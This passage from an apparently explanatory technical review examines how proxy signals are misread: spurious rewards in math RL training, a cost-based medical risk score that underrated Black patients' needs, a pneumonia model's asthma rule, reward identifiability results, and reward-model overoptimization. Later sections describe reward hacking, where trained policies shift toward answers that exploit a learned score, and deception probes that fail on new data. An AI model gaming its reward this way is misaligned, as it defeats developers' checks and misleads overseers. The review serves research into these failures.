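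This explanation fits the widest range of results but is also the least specific. It doesn't identify which ability will emerge or why an update with no expected direction should bring it out. Clipping, recall and a better answer format could all be ways this happens. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in RLVR rewards, treats the dispute as open.

### What a rising score shows about the reward

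Qwen2.5-Math-7B gains a lot on MATH-500 from both informative and uninformative rewards, so a gain shows that the training as a whole raised the score but provides little evidence about the reward. Without the random-reward runs, a developer would have attributed the full 29.1-point gain from correct rewards to their correctness. Only the 7.7 points by which correct rewards beat random ones are evidence that correctness mattered.

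Even that comparison assumes that the two effects are additive, which they may not be. With correct rewards, the share of answers containing code rose at first and then fell as the model became better at solving problems in words. This suggests that the model was learning something from correct rewards that it did not learn from random ones.

*Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including uninformative rewards as a control. These checks expose different mistakes:

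- **A random-reward arm** shows how much improvement happens without information about correctness. It needs several runs, because a single one could miss a large effect or exaggerate a small one. Reporting only the run with the best test score would also use the correct answers to select the model, which brings back the information that the random reward was meant to exclude.
- **Uncontaminated questions** would have exposed most of the problem for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025. They would not have exposed it for the mid-training OLMo checkpoint, which improved on newly generated problems.
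- **Several model families** would have shown that the gain depended on Qwen, but not whether the cause was memory, code or formatting.

### When the gain does not transfer

Shao and colleagues tested two published training methods that had worked well on Qwen models. One rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer, and the other trains on a single problem. Both worked again on Qwen models but often produced no gain on other model families. A developer who attributed the gains to the reward would have expected them on those models too.

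The difference between models makes sense if the random reward mainly strengthens existing habits. Code helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but one version of OLMo2-7B already used it in 98% of its answers and was right only 21% of the time when it did, compared with 40% when it didn't. Making Llama3.1-8B-Instruct start with Python cut its score from 36.8% to 15.2%. The reward can also fail to help Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a new task, because the model stopped using code when the researchers retold familiar problems as different stories.

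Correct rewards can still be necessary. The OLMo checkpoint at the end of pretraining would have improved by about 75 points less with random rewards than with correct ones.

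## Medical risk scores read as measures of need

American health systems use risk scores to decide who gets extra care, so misreading a score can leave sick people without help. One widely used score accurately predicted how much patients' care would cost, but health systems read it as a measure of how much care patients needed. In an earlier project, researchers accurately predicted which hospital patients would die of pneumonia, and hoped to use such predictions to decide who could stay at home.

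### Predicted cost and the need for care

Many health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used of these tools. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

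The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling any of their patients above the 55th percentile.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, insurance claims and health records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared patients with the same score R and checked whether

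E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black],

first with Y as cost and then with Y as health.

| Patients with the same score | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $4,995 | $5,147 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $34,059 | $35,541 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 3.8 | 4.8 |

The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. But at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often a patient sees a doctor, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

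The gap arose because health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, by an average of $1,801 per year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. An accurate prediction of cost will therefore tend to be lower for a Black patient than for an equally ill White patient. Overall averages hid this problem because Black patients had more illnesses, which made their average cost higher than that of White patients ($8,442 against $7,540).

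The usual accuracy checks could not reveal any of this because they compared the score with cost, which it predicted well. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it graded them on how well they predicted cost. Cost was a reasonable choice because sicker patients usually cost more, insurers record costs carefully, and the programmes exist partly to save money.

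### Choosing a different label

The outcome a model learns to predict is its *label*. To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors the same way, again without race, and looked at the patients each one placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
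|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-priority group. A developer who looked only at accuracy might have thought the choice unimportant, because each predictor was reasonably good at finding patients who scored high on the other labels.

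The study's best-known figure, an increase in the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a different calculation. Starting with the original score, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This calculation uses how ill people turned out to be, which nobody knows at enrolment, so the 26.7% share from the new predictor is a better guide to what changing the label can achieve.

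Doctors' judgement did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while selecting those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They were working toward a better label for a future version of the product.

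The programme ought to enrol the people it would help most, and health systems assume that these are the people with the greatest needs. But a patient may have several serious illnesses that extra nursing would hardly affect. Using the number of chronic conditions as the label removes a known distortion, though that number is still a proxy for how much the programme would help.

Later work found that developers can reduce the problem even if cost is the only label they have. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. They trained one model to predict cost from everything available, and another to predict it without past costs or demographic information. Whatever the size of the programme, selecting patients with the second model enrolled more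 Black patients and more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year.

This contradicts the common advice to give a model all the data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain why with an example from policing, where arrests stand in for crimes. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer crimes to get the same record, yet is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime. They prove that a developer should leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it correlates positively with the proxy and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the prediction is linear in that input. Developers can check the first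 correlation in their data, but the second usually requires an assumption about an outcome they can't observe.

Some tools for finding bias also examine the choice of label. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, which covers models of hospital readmission, asks whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method for identifying the least biased label from a small sample of 1,024 patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the cost score would have passed a conventional check of construct validity. That is probably true of a check against spending, but comparing a score with illness in each group, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, is also fairly conventional.

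### A true rule about asthma

In the mid-1990s, a project based at the University of Pittsburgh tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died. The models predicted survival well. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

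On one of the project's datasets, a method that produced readable rules learned that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the rule was true of the patients in the data. Hospitals usually sent people with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. The models could not separate these explanations because their 46 inputs included neither intensive care nor how long a patient had waited to seek care.

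Invented numbers show why the rule would have been dangerous.

| Patients | Current treatment | Risk of death under current treatment | Risk of death at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Intensive care | 2% | 20% |
| No asthma, mild pneumonia | Ordinary ward | 1% | 1% |
| No asthma, severe pneumonia | Ordinary ward | 15% | 30% |

A model trained on hospital records learns to predict the values in the third column. If a hospital sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 3%, the patients with mild pneumonia do just as well, but deaths among 1,000 patients with asthma rise from 20 to 200. The decision to admit a patient depends on how much being in hospital lowers their risk, which is the difference between the last two columns. That difference is largest for patients with asthma. Their predicted risk was low because of the treatment that the hospital would now withhold.

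The project's researchers knew they were making an assumption. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, wrote that a model trained only on inpatients had learned to predict a low risk of *inpatient* death. Cooper and colleagues wrote that using the predictions meant assuming that a patient at very low risk in hospital would also be at very low risk at home. This assumption is reasonable for mild pneumonia but fails for asthma.

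No patient was harmed, because the team never used its most accurate models, neural networks. On one dataset a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a visible weight. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight. They could have repaired the neural network for asthma as well, but they rejected it because they couldn't tell what other such patterns it had learned.

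Their caution was justified. Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on the pneumonia data. It adds up separate contributions from each input and some pairs of inputs, and displays each contribution as a graph. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. It learned the asthma pattern again, and it also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly because they too had received earlier or more aggressive care. In a 2017 abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says the old neural network probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed because the rule-learning method had produced no rules about them.

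A doctor can remove a suspicious pattern from a readable model, but this doesn't show how risky treatment at home would be. If the doctor sets the contribution of asthma to zero, a patient with asthma gets the same score as an otherwise similar patient without it. That score still understates the risk at home if asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous. Making the contribution positive requires a guess about its size, since the data contain nobody treated at home. The doctor also has to recognize the pattern as suspicious, and could easily miss a less surprising one.

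### When the decision changes the data

The cost score underestimated the needs of Black patients from the start, on the same kind of data developers had used to check it, and a better label reduced the error. The pneumonia model already predicted death, the outcome doctors wanted to prevent, so a better label would not have helped. Its predictions for patients with asthma would have been right until a hospital acted on them.

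van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a general account of such failures. If π(t | x) is the chance that a patient with characteristics x receives treatment t, then

P(death | x) = Σ π(t | x) · P(death under t | x),

where the sum covers all the treatments. A risk score estimates the left side, which depends on how doctors currently treat people. When doctors use the score to change π, they change the quantity that it was estimating.

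In the invented example, with 1,000 patients in each group, the score's AUROC would fall from 0.78 to 0.65 once patients with asthma were sent home, because many patients with low scores would now die. Hospital staff who monitored the score would eventually notice the drop, but retraining on the new records would not fix the problem permanently. The new model would predict a 20% risk for patients with asthma, so the hospital would admit them again and their death rate would fall to 2%. The next model would learn from that lower rate, and the hospital would send them home again.

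Monitoring can also miss the harm entirely. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical cancer centre that has given radiotherapy to all its patients near the end of life and now wants to treat fewer. It uses a model to predict survival and treats only the patients predicted to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most. They die sooner, as the model predicted, which raises its AUROC.

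A fall in accuracy can also be a good sign. If doctors give an effective drug to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, many of the predicted heart attacks won't happen. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a simple setting with two groups of patients who previously received the same treatment. They prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after it guides treatment, using it has not changed anyone's risk, so it was useless for the decision. Accuracy after deployment therefore can't show whether a score is helping unless we also know how doctors treated patients before and which patients benefit from the treatment.

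Obermeyer and colleagues had to consider the same problem in their study. If the care programme had quickly improved enrolled patients' health, their later health would have understated how much they had needed the programme. The researchers ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind.

For pneumonia, the ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home. Cooper and colleagues considered this unethical because it would send some severely ill people home. They suggested randomly assigning doctors instead, so that only some could consult the model, and then comparing how the two groups' patients fared and how many stayed at home. Such a trial would measure the effect of using the score even if nobody knew what the score measured.

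## What each success depended on

In all seven cases, the method needed less from the signal than people claimed the signal provided. The last column of this table lists the conditions under which the signal could provide what the method needed.

| Signal | Reading | What it measured, as far as researchers know | What the use needed | When that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions learned from preferences | How desirable each step is | Roughly the optimal advantage, if people choose by regret | The same best policy | The best action in every state scores 0, and actions keep leading to the same places |
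| Chat reward models | How good an answer is | What raters choose, including some habits unrelated to quality | Better answers score higher | Raters' habits go along with quality in the answers being scored |
| Value networks | Expected future reward | Often little more than how hard the problem is | A baseline that doesn't depend on the action | The actual reward, not the critic, shows how the action turned out |
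| Process reward models trained on continuations | Whether the step is correct | The completing model's chance of success | Right final answers score higher | People use the last score, and only to choose among answers |
| Truth and deception probes | Whether a statement is true or deceptive | Depending on the probe, the prescribed answer, compliance, the subject of deception or something close to belief | Deceptive responses score higher | Whatever the probe detects goes along with deception |
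| Random rewards | Which answers are correct | Nothing | A training process that brings out existing abilities | The model already has a useful habit to strengthen |
| Medical risk scores | Need for care, or risk at home | Future cost, or risk of death under current treatment | People who need care most rank highest | Spending follows illness equally in every group, or treatment stays the same |

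Some of these conditions are mathematical, so a developer can establish them before using the signal. Others are facts about a dataset, a hospital or a language model, and can change without warning.

### Which changes to a reward are harmless

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for whether a use can tolerate uncertainty about a reward. Let R be the true reward, f(R) the data that a learner sees, such as a person's choices, and g(R) the result that the learner wants, such as the best policy. With unlimited data, the learner finds some reward R′ that fits, so f(R′) = f(R), but the data can't show whether R′ is the true one. The uncertainty is harmless if, for every pair of rewards,

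f(R′) = f(R) implies g(R′) = g(R).

The learner may then have the wrong reward but will still get the right result.

If the result is the set of best policies, Skalse and colleagues can say exactly which changes to the reward are harmless. R′ has the same best policies as R if and only if there is a number Ψ(s) for each state such that

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that are optimal under R and for no others. Ψ is then the optimal value function under the new reward. Potential-based shaping meets this condition, and so does multiplying every reward by the same positive number. A third harmless change is *redistribution*, which moves reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average. If Ψ is 0 everywhere, the condition says that the best actions have an expected reward of 0 and all others less. The optimal advantage meets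 this condition, which is why Knox and colleagues could show that using it as a reward preserves the best policies.

For example, suppose an agent in one of two states, A or B, can stay or move to the other, and the discount γ is 0.5. The shaped reward below uses a potential of 0 for A and 6 for B. The pass/fail score is 0 for an optimal action and −1 for any other.

| | True reward | Shaped reward | Optimal advantage | Pass/fail score |
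|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −6 | −4.5 | −1 |
| *Return from A: go to B and stay* | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| *Return from A: stay in A* | 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| *Return from A: keep moving back and forth* | 0 | 0 | −3 | −0.67 |

The four signals differ on nearly every action, but going to B and staying there is the best policy under all of them. However, the pass/fail score ranks the other two policies in the wrong order. This could matter in practice, because training often stops before it finds the best policy. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that two rewards rank all policies in the same order only if they differ by scaling, shaping and redistribution.

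### What the data leave open

How much a learner can find out about the reward depends on the data. A learner watching an agent that always acts optimally can't tell the four signals in the table apart. This doesn't matter if the aim is to train another agent for the same environment, since all four lead to the same best policy.

An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its reward than one that always acts optimally. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ⋆(s, a)), where β sets how reliably it picks the better action, so it makes small mistakes more often than serious ones. Skalse and colleagues show that its behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, which would rule out the pass/fail score.

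Noise also makes comparisons more informative. If people follow the Bradley–Terry formula, how often they prefer one outcome to another shows how much better it is, whereas people who never make a mistake reveal only the order. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 5 or a gamble that pays 9 half the time and otherwise nothing. The certain reward is better, since the gamble averages 4.5. Squaring every reward keeps the outcomes in the same order but makes the gamble better, 40.5 against 25. Error-free comparisons of outcomes can't distinguish the two sets of rewards, so an agent that learns from them could choose the wrong option.

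All of these results assume that the learner uses the reward in the environment where it learned it. Skalse and Abate show why this matters with the example of a slippery floor, where an agent that tries to step right is equally likely to go right, up-right or down-right. One reward might give 1 for each of these movements, and another might give −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour on this floor. On a dry floor the agent always goes straight, so it gets −1 for stepping right under the second reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the effects of an action change, a reward that fits the old data perfectly may give that action any expected reward. The proof requires a reward that depends on where the agent ends up. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, it can't be redistributed among outcomes in this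 way, though shaping can still cause problems.

The discount factor must also stay the same. If γ rises to 0.9 in the two-state example, going to B and staying there has a true return of 27, compared with 10 for staying in A. Under the shaped reward, going to B returns 3 and staying in A returns 10, so the agent stays in A.

### Wrong theories of the person

Skalse and colleagues assumed that the learner knows how people's preferences produce their behaviour. Skalse and Abate dropped this assumption for *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a learner infers a person's reward from what the person does. In a 2022 paper, they compared several theories of behaviour and studied how wrong each can be before the learner infers a reward whose best policies are wrong.

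A learner that assumes people are Boltzmann-rational will still find the best policies, even if the assumption is very wrong, as long as people take every action at least occasionally and take the best ones most often. Suppose three options are worth 2, 1 and 0 to someone who chooses them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. No Boltzmann-rational person with these values would choose the worst option more often than the middle one. With β = 1, the learner would infer that the first option is worth 1.79 more than the second, and the third 1.10 more than the second. It would rank the lower two in the wrong order but still identify the best option.

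A learner with a wrong theory can recover the order of all policies only if the theory is wrong about β alone. The theory that people always act optimally works only if it is exactly right. If someone takes the slower of two routes one day in ten, a learner with this theory concludes that both routes are equally good.

These guarantees also require the learner to know the person's discount and the effects of each action. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a slightly wrong discount can lead to a reward that is more than slightly wrong, contrary to what they expected in 2022. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means they rank all policies in the same order, 1 means the opposite order, and unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the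 discount or the effects of actions, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the result about the effects of actions to any policy that can be derived from Q⋆.

A small error in the discount can have a large effect because the learned reward can contain shaping terms of any size. Suppose the discount is 0.90, and the learned reward gives 900 too much for entering a stopover and 1,000 too little for leaving it on the next step. The errors cancel, because 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0, so they don't affect behaviour and the data can't rule them out. At a discount of 0.91, they add up to −10. An agent that plans with this discount will avoid the stopover even if stopping there is worth 5 more than going straight on.

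Skalse and Abate also showed that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. If someone chooses one of two options 50.1% of the time, a slight error in measurement could make the other look better. This mistake is not very serious, because such a person hardly cares which option they get. Errors in the discount can be more serious, because the hidden terms can outweigh important preferences.

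These are worst cases, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does. A learner that prefers simple or small rewards would probably avoid errors of 1,000 that cancel exactly. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might restore some guarantees, as long as the true reward remains among them.

### When the right order is enough

For choosing among finished answers, the requirements are much weaker. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, call a learned score r̂ *order consistent* if, for any two answers with different true rewards,

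(r̂₁ − r̂₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0.

Best-of-N needs the reward model to score better answers higher, but the size of the gap doesn't matter. If the order is right, it picks the best answer whether or not raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Sun and colleagues therefore propose a simpler reward model, an ordinary classifier that predicts whether an answer won its comparison without using the competing answer as input.

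They also ask when a model that agrees with raters will rank answers in the true order of quality. Their proof assumes that raters are never worse than chance and are right more often when the answers differ more in quality. This allows for careless raters but not raters with a shared bias. If most raters prefer the longer answer even when the shorter one is better, they are worse than chance on those pairs, and a model that learns from them will get the order wrong.

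The guarantee is also weak at realistic levels of agreement. Even if a reward model agrees with raters on 99% of pairs, the theorem's best guarantee is that it orders at least 60% of pairs correctly. That figure requires raters to be at least 97% reliable on every pair, and it falls if they are less reliable on some. For the chat reward models described earlier, agreement with raters was often far below 99%. The result explains why a wrong formula for human choice needn't matter, but it gives little assurance that a particular reward model has the right order.

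Training a policy depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, doubling every score changes the best policy but not the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues showed that the gaps also affect how quickly the policy learns.

### Three reasons for success, one with a guarantee

In some cases, the method works because *its use of the signal doesn't depend on the difference* between what the signal measures and what people think it measures. Only this reason comes with a guarantee, because the proofs hold for every signal that meets their assumptions, even in untested cases.

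| Use | What the proof guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Critic as a baseline | The average update is right | The baseline doesn't depend on the action, the return is the actual one, and nothing clips the update |
| Optimal advantage as a reward | The best policies stay the same | The highest score in every state is exactly 0, and the effects of actions don't change |
| Best-of-N | The best sampled answer wins | The score puts all the sampled answers in the right order |

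The guarantee for baselines is the most useful in practice because even a badly trained critic can meet its assumptions, though the critic's noise may slow training. The other two guarantees require a property that a learned signal usually has only approximately.

In other cases, *the two quantities coincide on the data*. This explains much of the success of chat reward models, many truth probes and the medical scores. The agreement covers only the cases that people have checked. Jayabahu trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the ally-and-rival game with different step and batch sizes. On conversations with rivals, the probe fitted to ally conversations had an AUROC for truth of 0.056 in one model and 0.815 in the other. The models also behaved differently toward rivals, but no one could have predicted from the labels for the ally conversations whether the probe's ranking would reverse.

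The choice of clips that people compare can similarly hide the difference between two models of their preferences. Knox and colleagues note that the regret and partial return models predict the same choices if both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, and the outcome of every action is certain. A researcher who collected only such comparisons could not tell which model was right.

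Selecting answers with a process reward model trained on continuations depends on the accuracy of its final scores. A finished answer's chance of success is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so if the scores were exact, choosing the answer with the highest final score would always find a right answer if there was one. Learned scores are estimates, and their accuracy on new answers depends on how much those answers resemble the training data.

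With random rewards, the gain came from *the model or the training method* rather than the signal, so no property of the signal can guarantee such a gain. The same is partly true of the length formula that Singhal and colleagues used, because much of the answers' quality seems to have come from the starting model and the drift penalty.

Researchers disagree about the source of such a gain, so it is hard to say when it will recur. Chen and colleagues doubt that Qwen2.5-Math had memorised their training problems, because their datasets aren't among the model's listed training sources. But the strongest evidence of memorisation concerns the test questions in MATH-500, not the training problems. The gain should disappear on new questions if it comes from memorisation, but if it comes from a habit such as writing code, it should carry over to new questions where code helps.

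## When distribution shift or stronger optimization turns a misreading into a failure

New data, stronger optimization and a new use can each expose a misreading, as in the example of the fruit packer's redness score. Some of the seven cases failed for more than one of these reasons.

### New data

Jayabahu's probe was fitted on conversations with allies, and it failed on new data in which the listener had become a rival. The stored advantages failed the same way when someone swapped the doors. Random rewards are a looser example. Their gains often vanished on newer questions and other model families.

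A policy can also create new data just by improving. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm learned to put a cube in a tray while a vision-language model judged from a camera image whether it had succeeded. Training used only successes that the simulator had confirmed, and the judge had no influence on the policy, so training did not reward the policy for fooling the judge.

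| | Before training | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that left the cube hanging from the gripper | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of hanging cubes that the judge accepted as successes | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Attempts with a hanging cube that the judge accepted | 5.0% | 0.9% |

More of the remaining failures had the cube below the tray's rim, which hid the gap under it. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 such cubes and none of the 160 that hung above the rim. The robot made fewer undetected mistakes overall, but anyone who relied on the judge's original error rate would overestimate how many of the remaining mistakes it would catch. Improvement was only part of the cause of the rise in acceptance, since more than half of the rise also appeared when Guan and colleagues refitted the policy to all its attempts, good and bad.

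### A new use

Critics failed this way when their estimates replaced the actual reward. The same happened to learned advantages when an agent added them up, and to the cost score when health systems used it to judge need. Using predicted risk to send pneumonia patients home would have been a new use of the predictions, and it would also have led to new data by changing the patients' treatment.

A score can even be exactly right for one decision and wrong for the next. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses models whose training penalizes some errors more than others. Suppose a clinic considers a missed illness nine times as bad as a false alarm, and weights its training data accordingly. If a patient's true chance of illness is q, the ideal score is

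s = 9q / (9q + 1 − q).

A model gives a score of 0.5 to patients with a 10% chance of illness. One clinic treats everyone who scores at least 0.5, which is the right policy given its costs. A second clinic wants to treat only people who are more likely ill than not. It might read 0.5 as a 50% chance and treat people whose risk is 10%.

Anyone who knows the weights can convert these scores back into probabilities. But training usually also penalizes complexity, and Gans warns that this can push quite different patients toward the same score, in which case converting the scores can't recover the difference between them.

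### Three kinds of answer

Stronger optimization caused some policies to answer mathematics problems with polite phrases and others to become overconfident when developers penalized length. Such failures can happen even when the signal looks excellent before optimization. Suppose a chat model gives three kinds of answer.

| Answer | Share before training | Score | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.300 | 1 | 1 |
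| Bad | 0.699 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploiting | 0.001 | 2 | −1 |

Training with a drift penalty of strength β ideally multiplies each answer's share by exp(score/β), then rescales the shares to add up to one. A smaller β means stronger optimization. For β = 1/3, the multipliers are about 20.1 for good answers, 1 for bad ones and 403 for exploiting ones. Multiplying the original shares by these gives 6.03, 0.70 and 0.40, which rescale to 84.5%, 9.8% and 5.7%. The mean true worth is then 0.845 − 0.057 = 0.79.

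| β | Good answers | Exploiting answers | Mean score | Mean true worth | Drift (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 53.6% | 0.5% | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 1/3 | 84.5% | 5.7% | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 66.2% | 32.8% | 1.32 | 0.33 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 98.7% | 1.99 | −0.97 | 6.8 |

The mean score rises with each row of the table, while the true worth peaks near β = 0.35 and then falls sharply. Answers that exploit the score become more common from the start, but at first the gain from good answers outweighs the loss from exploiting ones.

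A check on ordinary samples would probably miss the problem. Before training, the score has a correlation of 0.98 with true worth, and it correctly orders 99.5% of pairs of answers that differ in worth. A developer who read 500 random answers would have a 61% chance of seeing no exploiting answer.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) makes the general point that a reward model with a small average error before optimization can still lead to a policy with high regret. In the example, the score's average error before training is only 0.003, but at β = 0.1 the regret is 1.97, almost the largest possible.

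Making the exploiting answers rarer reduces the error but gives little protection against stronger optimization. They outnumber good answers once the optimization strength, 1/β, exceeds log(0.3/share), where share is their initial share of answers. This threshold is 5.7 for a share of one in a thousand and 12.6 for one in a million, so making the exploit a thousand times rarer raises the threshold by a factor of only about 2.2.

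### Measuring overoptimization

The pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it carefully for language models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, took the place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimized GPT-3 models against those. The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score roughly followed

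d(a − b·d) for best-of-N, and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are fitted constants. For best-of-N, the peak is at d = a/2b. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline was slower. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better within that data but not beyond it. Random error alone can't explain the decline. If the score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high scores partly selects for luck. When quality and noise have equal variances, an answer that scores four points above average has an expected quality only two points above average. High scores therefore overstate quality, but a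 higher score still means higher expected quality.

Their gold model was itself a reward model, so the experiment left out any difference between human ratings and what people really want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the last.

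The newest work asks how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model answers as having independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. They prove that no policy with a drift of at most K, trained on M comparisons, can gain more than

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the prompt. Drift beyond log(1 + 2pM) therefore can't raise this limit. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the part of the limit that depends on data by only 37%.

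In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, the best achievable gain grew roughly with √log M. This curve fit the results closely (R² = 0.992 for the smallest reward model), but log M fit almost as well (0.990).

The theorem limits the gain but doesn't predict a decline. In the proof, the score is the expected true reward given all the comparisons, so raising the average score raises the average true reward by the same amount. A decline therefore requires a reward model that uses its data less well than this ideal one.

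### Where a drift penalty helps

In the three-answer example, a drift penalty with β = 1/3 prevents the collapse, but the developer has to get its strength about right without seeing the true worth. Gao and colleagues found that a drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result could depend on their training settings.

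In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give conditions under which a penalty guarantees improvement. In an earlier paper, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues called a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, but hardly any imperfect proxy meets this standard. Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before training. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the base policy's.

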